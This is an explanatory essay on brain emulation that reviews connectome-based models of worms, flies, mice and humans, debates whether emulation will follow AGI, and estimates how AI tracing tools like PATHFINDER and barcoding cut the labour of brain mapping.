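# Brain emulation after advanced AI: how far AI would speed it up, and who would still want it

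## What a brain emulation is and how far the work has come

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The term covers worm and fly brains as well as human ones, and emulating a human brain is often called mind uploading. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out the idea as a technical programme in a 2008 roadmap. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed progress in a nematode worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Their review is technical and does not cover consciousness or whether a person's character would survive the process.

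Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in sharply distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory in its stored state or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

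Nobody yet knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), individual proteins and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits may or may not matter, and only experiments can settle it. The answer may also depend on what the emulation is for. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, compares the task to emulating a Commodore 64 computer, where the old software has to run unmodified but everything beneath it can be replaced. It is much less clear which parts of a brain have to be preserved and which can be replaced.

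Most AI is neither a simulation nor an emulation of a brain. A large language model can finish a sentence as a person would, but its architecture is different from a brain's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares this to an aeroplane flying without feathers or flapping. Forecasts of emulation usually compare it with this kind of AI, for which they use three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though the exact threshold varies between writers. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the pace of science as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

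The standard for success also depends on whether the model represents a particular individual's brain. A generic emulation behaves like a brain of its species without copying any individual. A personal emulation keeps one person's memories and character, and continues to learn as that person would. Builders of a generic emulation can combine measurements from many brains and fill the gaps with averages, but a personal emulation has to reproduce what is peculiar to one brain. The Carboncopies Foundation doesn't count a model as an "upload" if it lacks an individual's specific memories or synaptic strengths, and considers such a model generic.

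To learn, an emulation also needs the brain's update rules. These are the rules by which activity changes neurons and synapses over minutes, days and years, including how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on a scale that runs from completely fixed synapses, through short-lived changes, to connections that grow and die back. A model with fixed synapses might react to a question much as the original would have when the brain was preserved, but it could not remember the conversation a day later. A personal emulation therefore needs update rules by definition, while a generic one could be useful for some research without them.

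### From tissue to a running model

The first step is to preserve and image the brain. Chemical fixation holds the structure in place. In the established method, technicians cut the tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. In expansion microscopy, the main alternative, they swell the preserved tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also keeps molecular labels, while electron microscopy captures very little molecular information.

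Next, software aligns the images and identifies which parts of each belong to which neuron, a step called segmentation. People then find and correct the software's errors, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them.

A connectome leaves out most of what neurons do. As the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука notes in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?"), it shows which cells touch and how many times, but not how strong a signal passes at a contact or how that contact changes with learning. Researchers study these in living animals by inserting electrodes, making active neurons glow under a microscope, or using optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on and off with light. For any one individual, they have to make these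 recordings before imaging the brain, because imaging destroys it. They must then infer from the brain's structure anything they didn't record. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no experiment has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

The last step is to run the model. Each neuron is represented by a set of equations, and modellers adjust the parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They can then test the model against recordings they didn't use for this fitting, or give it a simulated or robotic body and an environment to act in, and compare its behaviour with the animal's. A body also matters because it supplies the senses and many of the hormones that a brain responds to.

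Schons thinks any viable emulation must include the wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all four.

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion. The number of synapses in a human brain is known much less precisely. One working figure is about 170 trillion, but Schons says that 600 synapses per neuron is five to ten times too few, which implies a total of roughly 260 to 520 trillion.

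### Worms and flies

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its first connectome in 1986, and about ten more have followed. Models that join its neurons to a simulated body and surroundings now reproduce basic behaviours, but there is still no convincing emulation of the animal, as sceptics often point out. Schons attributes this to missing activity data, which is a reasonable explanation but also means that four decades with a full wiring diagram were not enough. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in an immobilised worm and less than a third in a moving one, because no current algorithm can track the crawling worm as it twists.

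Work on the fruit fly has gone further. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, a collaboration of researchers and volunteers, completed a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned it into a computer simulation. Each simulated neuron adds up incoming current, which gradually leaks away, and fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. The connections between neurons, and the number of synapses in each connection, come from the connectome. Separate software predicted from the brain images which transmitter each synapse uses, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

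When the modellers switch on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads through several synapses to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model also identifies the cells in between. The Berkeley group tested those predictions in live flies with optogenetics, and Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that some held and some did not. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain stayed silent, which kept it from interfering with feeding, and that the model does not fly, court or learn. Still, it reproduced a real reflex from measured wiring and very crude assumptions, which was not certain to work. A second model from 2024, of the fly's visual system, predicted which neurons respond to different visual stimuli. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the Princeton neuroscientist Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, describes such work as the start of a new field. The article also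 reports continuing debate over how much structure reveals about function.

### The embodied fly of March 2026

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. The next day its chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Neither he nor the company's longer technical post explains how that figure was measured.

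That post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more careful. Shiu, by then the company's head of engineering (and a co-author of the 2025 survey), was part of the team. They joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model of the fly's body, in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
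2. The brain model passes the activity through its connections.
3. The program reads a handful of output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. One sets forward speed, two steer, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team used only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affected the body. The flickering visual activity in the video had little influence on the fly's behaviour. The synapses are fixed, so the fly cannot form long-term memories, according to Andregg.

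Neuroscientists objected mainly to how the work was divided between the simulated brain and the simulated body. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command like "forward" into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the connectome with little change to the video. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network connected to this body might also produce a walking fly.

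In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very realistically, though no such animal could exist, so lifelike behaviour isn't evidence that a brain model is faithful. The journal's reviewers agreed with the criticism of Eon, but one asked for runs with shuffled or random wiring, to show that the worm's connectome contributed nothing in particular. Another suspected that rhythmic walking is an easy case and that visual navigation would be harder to fake.

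The two set-ups also differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect its parts, while Eon Systems describes hand-set mappings and controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, the ability to walk comes from outside the connectome, so the objection still applies. Eon showed that a model built on measured wiring can run in a closed loop with a body and select among a few behaviours through neurons that biologists already associate with them. It did not show that the brain model produces the movements, needs the fly's own wiring to make its selections, or preserves anything of one particular fly. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a "digital twin" or "embodied model".

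Some of the missing anatomy has since been mapped. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a connectome, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has over 166,000 neurons and is the largest brain map so far. Hobbyists soon used it to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations lack a full loop from sensation to movement. One was so closely fitted to a single music track that it failed on others.

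*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the method, because the walking rhythm comes from the wiring rather than from a ready-made controller. The team, which included two of the people behind the digital sphinx, simulated the nerve cord and activated its descending inputs in turn. The neuron that drove rhythmic leg activity most strongly was one that biologists already knew as a command cell for walking. By pruning the network, the team isolated a minimal rhythm-generating circuit of three neurons.

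### Mice and humans

No whole-brain connectome exists for any mammal. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest in a human is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

One model nevertheless has as many neurons as a human brain. Schons dates it to 2024, but the group behind it, at Fudan University in Shanghai, released a preprint in 2022. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The model ran 65 times slower than a real brain when its neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, and about 119 times slower when they averaged 30. The usually quoted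 figure of 1/120 of real speed comes from the slower run.

Only the simulation's neuron count is on a human scale. The researchers inferred the wiring, which no one had traced, from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Schons puts the scan's resolution at a million times coarser than the width of a cell. Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, and the run covered about five minutes of biological time. The simulation is therefore good evidence about computing but almost none about whether anyone can copy a brain. Schons makes the same point about the worm. Hardware from the 1980s could already run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but he thinks the worm still lacks a great model because nobody has the data to set the model's parameters.

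## The argument that emulation will follow advanced AI

Even a worm emulation is waiting for measurements, and a human one would need vastly more of them. Making measurements and interpreting them is research, and AI may be doing much of the world's research well before neuroscientists, at their present pace, could finish the job. Many people who have thought about emulation therefore expect it to arrive after advanced AI, though not very long after. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

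1. Without AGI, the first human brain emulation is still decades away.
2. AGI will probably arrive sooner than that.
3. Much of the remaining work is research that AGI could do, and do faster than people.
4. So emulation will probably come after AGI, but earlier than it would have come if nobody had built AGI.

The conclusion makes one claim about whether AGI or emulation comes first and another about how long emulation takes to follow, and the two need different support. The order depends only on when AGI arrives and when neuroscientists would finish the first emulation without it. If AGI turned out to be useless to them, they would finish on their original schedule, decades from now, and AGI would still have come first. AGI's usefulness to neuroscience affects only the length of the wait, so evidence that AI is good at science does not by itself show that AGI will come first. Someone who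 thought AGI was a century away could expect emulation first, even if they were sure that AGI would finish emulation within a year of arriving.

### How the view developed

Most parts of the argument already appear in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop the year before. One reason they give for forecasting emulation is the risk that another technology, such as AI, might overtake it. In a short passage on alternative paths, they add that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation but would not rule it out. They also say that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience and perhaps help to develop emulation "for other purposes".

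They did not say whether emulation or AI would come first. If anything, they thought emulation was easier to forecast, because it had a well-defined goal that researchers could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. Some readers went further. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias welcomed the roadmap as a summary of "the most likely route to artificial intelligence", which reverses the argument that emulation will follow AI.

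Specialists disagreed about this for some years. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of discussion notes, describes a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Brain emulation was picked by 46 percent of participants at AGI conferences, but by none of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Respondents could choose several approaches, so picking emulation did not mean predicting that it would come first, but the most cited researchers evidently did not expect to need it.

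In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a September 2014 essay in The Conversation, Bostrom gave a reason to expect AI before emulation that doesn't depend on how fast AI is advancing on its own. He thought emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, and that cruder emulations with distorted, roughly human minds would probably come before a perfect copy of a person. But before researchers managed even the cruder ones, their work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. On this view, emulation research might itself lead to advanced AI.

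In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that advances in AI this century could quickly lead to "digital people", or to something of similar importance, because AI could automate the work of science and technology. The *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes describes a digital person as a computer simulation of a specific person living in a virtual environment. In the outline of his Cold Takes series, he singles out mind uploading as an "achievable-seeming technology" that could produce unprecedented productivity. Karnofsky was arguing that this century might be the most important in history, so he needed to claim only that digital people could follow AI quickly, and it mattered little whether that meant two years or fifteen.

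The ordering became popular because expectations about AI changed. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) says that earlier discussions generally assumed emulation was a long way off and AGI was very uncertain. Many people then came to expect AGI sooner, and some of them began to ask whether a concerted effort could speed emulation up enough to matter. Sandberg, who chaired the workshop with Allison Duettmann, called his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" He still treated the relation between the two technologies as open, fifteen years after the roadmap.

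### How far off emulation is without AGI

Sandberg (2014) made the most explicit attempt to estimate when emulation will arrive, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how widely the results vary. Sandberg assumed that emulation will arrive once three requirements are all met: a computer that can run the brain model within a project's budget, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

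In each of 100,000 runs, the program randomly chose the level of detail the emulation would need, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices. It also chose a date within the next 30 years for industrial-scale scanning research to begin. Scanning then took about 10 years, give or take 10. The time needed for the neuroscience had a spread three times as wide, because Sandberg considered it the hardest part to estimate.

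Among the successful runs, the median arrival date was 2064. A quarter reached emulation before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 percent before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, emulation never arrived because computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs would push the median to somewhere between 2064 and 2080, but Sandberg warned against reading that fifth as a serious estimate of the chance of failure.

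The result also depends on which computing price data Sandberg extrapolates. With an older data set, the median moved only to 2059, but the chance of success before 2040 rose to 10 percent and about half the runs never succeeded. Sandberg asks readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the inputs are largely his own guesses.

The model is useful here despite its age because it has no term for AI speeding up the research, which makes it close to a pure forecast of emulation in a world without AGI. Its account of the obstacles is more dated. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Schons, writing twelve years later, sees data rather than computing power as the main obstacle.

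Schons's own dates are earlier, and he calls them optimistic. He thinks that with about $100 million, researchers could produce an accurate, well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would move the human emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. These dates are for a generic human emulation. Emulating a particular person would be a further step, and he gives no date for it.

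Such forecasts may be too early. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, points out that emulation depends on a network of other technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. Any slow technology they leave out would delay emulation. Sandberg's model, for example, takes the latest of three dates as the arrival date, so adding a fourth requirement could make its forecast later but never earlier.

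More funding could weaken this argument. The field is tiny, and a programme funded like today's AI industry would surely go faster, but how much faster depends on what is missing. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that extra funding can buy more scanners and computers fairly easily, but is less effective at filling gaps in neuroscientific understanding. It is also unclear who would provide that much money before emulations of small brains had shown that the method works.

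A few people have been far more optimistic. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought scanning every synapse would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. More than three of the five years have passed, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. His case also relied heavily on AI, so his date is a poor counterexample to the claim that emulation is decades off without advanced AI. He proposed that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn the brain's "structural language" much as they had learned human language.

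These estimates make the first premise fairly secure. Even Schons's optimistic date is about two decades away, and it depends on emulating animals that nobody has emulated yet.

### Whether AGI will come sooner

AGI forecasts vary more, partly because forecasters define the term differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. It found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power now centre on the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

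If those forecasts are right, AGI will probably arrive well before emulation. AGI in the mid-2030s would come more than ten years before Schons's optimistic date for emulation and almost thirty years before Sandberg's median. In Sandberg's model, the chance that emulation will exist by then is below 2.4 percent.

Surveys of experts give later dates. In the largest recent one, which Sarma and colleagues cite, thousands of AI researchers estimated in 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their median answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before. Their median estimate for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, was 2116. The wording of a question alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

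An AGI date of 2047 roughly coincides with Schons's optimistic date for emulation, so which comes first depends on whose forecasts one compares. It would be unfair, though, to compare an optimistic date for emulation with a median date for AGI. Sandberg's model allows a fairer comparison. Assuming emulation ever arrives, the model gives it less than a one-in-four chance of coming first if AGI arrives in 2047, but makes it much more likely than not to come first if AGI arrives in 2116.

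These later dates probably overstate the chance that emulation comes first, because they are for AI more capable or more widely used than the argument requires. To speed up emulation, AI must do neuroscience research well, but it need not excel in every office job, and businesses need not have automated all labour. Expert forecasts have also been moving earlier, and Sarma and colleagues find the same trend across surveys, markets and computing models. They caution that there is no record of resolved AGI forecasts to check these methods against. AGI is likely to come before emulation on most current forecasts, but not all, and the slower experts' forecasts leave a real chance that emulation comes first.

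### What an emulation forecast has to state

Two people who agree about the neuroscience can still give emulation dates that are decades apart, because they may be forecasting different things. A date such as 2055 could be the year emulation would arrive if AGI never did, or an overall prediction that allows for the chance that AGI arrives first and speeds things up. Readers can't use the date properly unless the forecaster says which it is.

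A simple rule separates the two. Call the date on which emulation would arrive without AGI the no-AGI date, and the time from AGI to the first human emulation the delay. Then:

emulation date = the earlier of (no-AGI date) and (AGI date + delay)

An invented example shows how it behaves. Suppose the no-AGI date is 2055 and the delay is five years. (Estimates of the real delay range widely and need their own discussion.)

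| AGI arrives | AGI date plus delay | Emulation arrives | Which comes first | Years gained from AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2035 | AGI | 20 |
| 2040 | 2045 | 2045 | AGI | 10 |
| 2060 | 2065 | 2055 | Emulation | 0 |

Three forecasters who each believed a different row of the table would predict emulation in 2035, 2045 and 2055. They would disagree only about when AGI will arrive, though they would seem to disagree about brains. A fourth who shared their view of neuroscience but thought the three AGI dates equally likely would give 2045 as the middle estimate.

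Under this rule, emulation comes first only if the no-AGI date is earlier than the AGI date, regardless of the delay. The delay does matter to the other half of the conclusion, that AGI brings emulation forward. This happens only if AGI arrives before the no-AGI date by more than the delay. If AGI arrived in 2052, for example, it would take until 2057 to produce emulation, but neuroscientists would already have done so in 2055 without its help.

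A fixed delay after AGI is unrealistic, because an AGI that arrives in 2050 would start with twenty more years of maps, recordings and methods than one that arrives in 2030, and should have less left to do. Published forecasts also seldom fit either reading. Sandberg's comes close to a no-AGI date, but Schons's is harder to classify. He expects AI to automate nearly all proofreading in the coming years and to bring "extraordinary acceleration in some places", though he doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process. His forecast of the late 2040s therefore assumes a good deal of AI but not AGI, and using it as a no-AGI date requires that caveat.

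### AI that speeds up emulation before AGI exists

That mixture points to the argument's main weakness, which is the assumption that neuroscience will proceed at its old pace until AGI arrives and that everything will then accelerate. AI is improving gradually, and systems well short of AGI already help with brain mapping. The no-AGI date therefore depends on how good AI becomes without reaching AGI, and it could be much earlier.

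In the invented example, suppose such tools moved the no-AGI date from 2055 to 2045. If AGI came in 2030 or 2040, emulation would still follow five years later. But if AGI came in 2050, emulation would arrive five years before it instead of five years after. The tools would reverse the order for any AGI date between 2045 and 2055, and lengthen emulation's lead for any later date.

For the reversal to happen, AI has to become good enough to shorten the work on emulation by years, and then stall for long enough that neuroscientists can use it to finish. Progress might stall because current methods reach a limit, because money or chips run short, or because governments halt it.

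The combination is less far-fetched than it may sound, because some of the most useful tools are narrow. Software can follow a neuron through millions of images without being able to write essays or plan a business. In 2023, Schons found the idea of human brain emulation absurd. He now thinks that people alive today may see it, and he credits an AI tool for tracing neurons along with advances in microscopy and labelling. If AI stopped improving, neuroscientists would still have the tracing software and would keep finding uses for it.

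Narrow tools, however, can bring emulation forward only if they speed up the requirement that arrives last, because in Sandberg's model that requirement sets the date. Perfect software for interpreting scans would not help a project that was still waiting for the scans, or for experiments on how synapses change. To bring emulation forward by decades, AI would have to help with nearly every slow step, including designing experiments and discovering rules that nobody yet knows. An AI that could do all of that would be close to AGI by many definitions, and there might be little time for a stall between the two.

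Work on emulation also advances AI, as Bostrom expected. Before anyone scans a whole human brain, researchers will have spent years and a lot of money scanning smaller pieces and the brains of many animals. AI developers could train artificial networks to imitate the recorded activity, or borrow the brain's wiring patterns and learning rules, long before anyone could emulate a complete person. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention that an efficient simulation of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system. Any such gain would bring AGI closer along with emulation, which makes it harder for emulation to arrive first.

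The size of the gain is uncertain. Evolution may have fitted the brain's wiring so closely to its own neurons that the wiring would be of little use in a network made of very different parts. In that case, better scanning would help emulation but do little for AI, while better models of how neurons learn might help both. The Foresight Institute reports that people had raised the worry about boosting AI in this way but had reached no consensus.

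So far, AI has helped neuroscience more than neuroscience has helped AI. Language models reached their present abilities without a map of any mammal's brain. Niccolò Zanichelli, who later co-led the 2025 survey of the field, told the 2023 workshop that machine learning had revolutionised connectomics and was becoming a foundation of it.

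## Mapping a brain: where AI saves time and where it does not

Machine learning has changed how connectomics projects trace neurons far more than how they image brain tissue. Tracing neurons through a stack of images is computation, so better software speeds it up directly, and with more computers a project can trace many pieces of brain at once. Software can help only indirectly with the physical work of making the images, because someone has to cut or swell the tissue and pass all of it under a microscope.

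For years, imaging speed hardly mattered because tracing was so slow that it limited the pace of brain mapping. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) identified the automatic interpretation of images, rather than their acquisition, as the main bottleneck. As interpretation gets faster, imaging speed matters more.

### How software traces a neuron

A scan is a three-dimensional grid of grey points called voxels, each covering a cube of tissue perhaps 10 nanometres wide. Axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, are the hardest parts of a cell to segment. The thinnest are about 50 nanometres wide, or five voxels, and an axon can run for many centimetres.

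Google's flood-filling network traces one cell at a time, starting from a single voxel inside it. The network takes as input a small window of the image and a map of the voxels already assigned to the cell, and estimates which nearby voxels also belong to it. It then updates the map, moves the window to the edge of the filled region and repeats until it finds no more voxels to add. Because each estimate becomes part of the next input, the network can correct and extend the shape as it goes. Google reported that the method was about ten times as accurate as earlier deep-learning methods.

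The remaining mistakes are either split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces, or merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons. Merge errors do more damage because one false contact can fuse two complete cells with all their synapses, and a few more can join many cells together. Developers therefore prefer software that errs toward splitting. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, for example, first produced a deliberately fragmented segmentation with almost no false merges, then used software to join the fragments into larger pieces.

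Even rare errors add up along an axon. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if each section is 20 nanometres thick. If the software fails to follow the axon once in every 10,000 images, it will break the axon five times on average and trace fewer than one in a hundred such axons without a break. With a tenth as many errors, it would trace about 60 percent without a break. Each break disconnects the synapses beyond it from the rest of the neuron in the map until someone finds the missing piece.

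### What the errors cost

Proofreaders find these breaks and false joins by scrolling through the images. Schons reports that a fruit fly neuron takes them 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. The FlyWire map of the fly brain took about 33 person-years. By January 2025, proofreaders had cleaned up just over 1,700 axons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains 120,000 neurons. According to *Autoproof* (2025), it is intractable to ensure that an entire segmentation is correct, so teams aim for a certain level of completeness.

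*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues) describes the largest human brain sample mapped, a piece of cortex surgically removed from a patient with epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people.

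That figure could be wrong in either direction. The sample was a slab only 170 microns thick, so it contained just fragments of most neurons, and complete ones would take longer. But cortical neurons are larger than most, and smaller ones might take less time. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and most of those are very small.

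The usual estimate for mapping a mouse brain comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. It put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion, and estimated that the whole job would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *scaling connectomics* puts the labour at roughly 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping methods, says proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total cost. But its own breakdown, which adds $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, puts the share at 86 to 95 percent.

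An estimate of 100,000 person-years for a mouse's 70 million neurons works out to about three hours per neuron, far below the 40 hours that Schons mentions. The two estimates may assume different levels of completeness, but the labour that AI is supposed to save is still uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

### What PATHFINDER changes

In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a system for tracing neurons. It segments the images, lists possible ways to join the fragments, and checks whether each resulting shape is plausible for a neuron. A neural network does this last step. The developers trained it on thousands of human-verified reconstructions to score branching patterns, curvature and proportions. Human proofreaders make a similar check when they notice an axon with an impossible bend.

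In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They calculate that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as previously estimated.

Schons gives the rate as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. This is almost certainly the amount a person can check with the program's help, rather than the speed of a computer. Dividing 67,200 by 84 gives exactly 800, so both numbers appear to come from the same comparison, with 800 cubic microns an hour as the earlier estimate for a human proofreader. A computer's speed would also be a poor measure of labour, since adding a second computer would double it.

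On that reading, and counting 2,000 hours to a working year, the totals are:

| | Mouse brain (500 mm³) | Human brain (1.2 million mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| At 800 cubic microns an hour | 625 million hours, or about 310,000 person-years | 1.5 trillion hours, or about 750 million person-years |
| At 67,200 cubic microns an hour | 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years | 18 billion hours, or about 9 million person-years |

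This would make proofreading a mouse brain feasible. Wellcome's figures imply that a person-year of proofreading costs between $70,000 and $210,000, so 3,700 person-years would cost roughly $260–780 million. Proofreading would then cost between one and a few times as much as imaging, instead of far more. The work would fall about 27-fold from Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years. The headline reduction of 84-fold is larger because it is measured against an earlier, more pessimistic estimate.

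Even with PATHFINDER, proofreading the map of a human brain would take 100,000 people about 90 years. For a thousand people to finish in one year, software would have to cut the work by a further factor of about 9,000. The calculation extrapolates from a result about axons in one block of mouse cortex to every part of a much larger brain.

Further progress looks likely, though, partly because proofreaders' corrections make good training data. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released more than 716,000 expert decisions about split and merge errors from fly, zebrafish, mouse and human maps, and trained a single network on all of them. They still call proofreading the rate-limiting step. Schons says many experts think the field is on track to solve it soon. People would then need to check only a sample of neurons to measure the error rate, and the sample size would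 barely depend on the size of the brain.

If so, only the computation remains. A human brain scanned at 10 nanometres has about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, and segmentation takes very roughly 1,000 to 100,000 arithmetic operations per voxel. One AI chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 40 to 4,000 years, so a few thousand chips could finish in a year. AI companies already run much larger clusters.

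Storage is harder. Google Research has said that a human connectome could require up to a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), which it considered beyond existing technology. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate more, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, but are less worried. One compression method can shrink electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing. That would leave about 16 to 22 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), a very large archive but one that engineers could plan today.

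### Barcodes that make neurons easier to tell apart

E11 Bio changes the tissue so that software can trace it more easily, rather than improving the software. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), who released the organisation's PRISM system, compare ordinary tracing to navigating a black-and-white subway map with millions of tracks, and PRISM in effect colours those tracks.

Researchers inject a living mouse with viruses that carry the genes for 18 marker proteins. Each infected neuron makes a random subset of these proteins, which spread through its branches. After the mouse dies, technicians swell its brain tissue fivefold, stain it for a few of the proteins and image it, then repeat the staining and imaging for the next few. The combination of proteins in each neuron serves as its barcode, and about 262,000 combinations are possible. If a damaged section interrupts an axon, software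 can match the pieces on either side by their barcode without tracing the axon between them.

In a pilot on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with single-colour labels. The barcodes also let software correct errors across gaps of hundreds of microns.

A human brain has too many neurons for each to have its own barcode, but that may not matter much. Twenty-five proteins would give about 34 million combinations for 80 billion neurons, so thousands of neurons would share each barcode. Mix-ups are most likely between neurons that touch. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Software could settle many of those cases from the neurons' positions.

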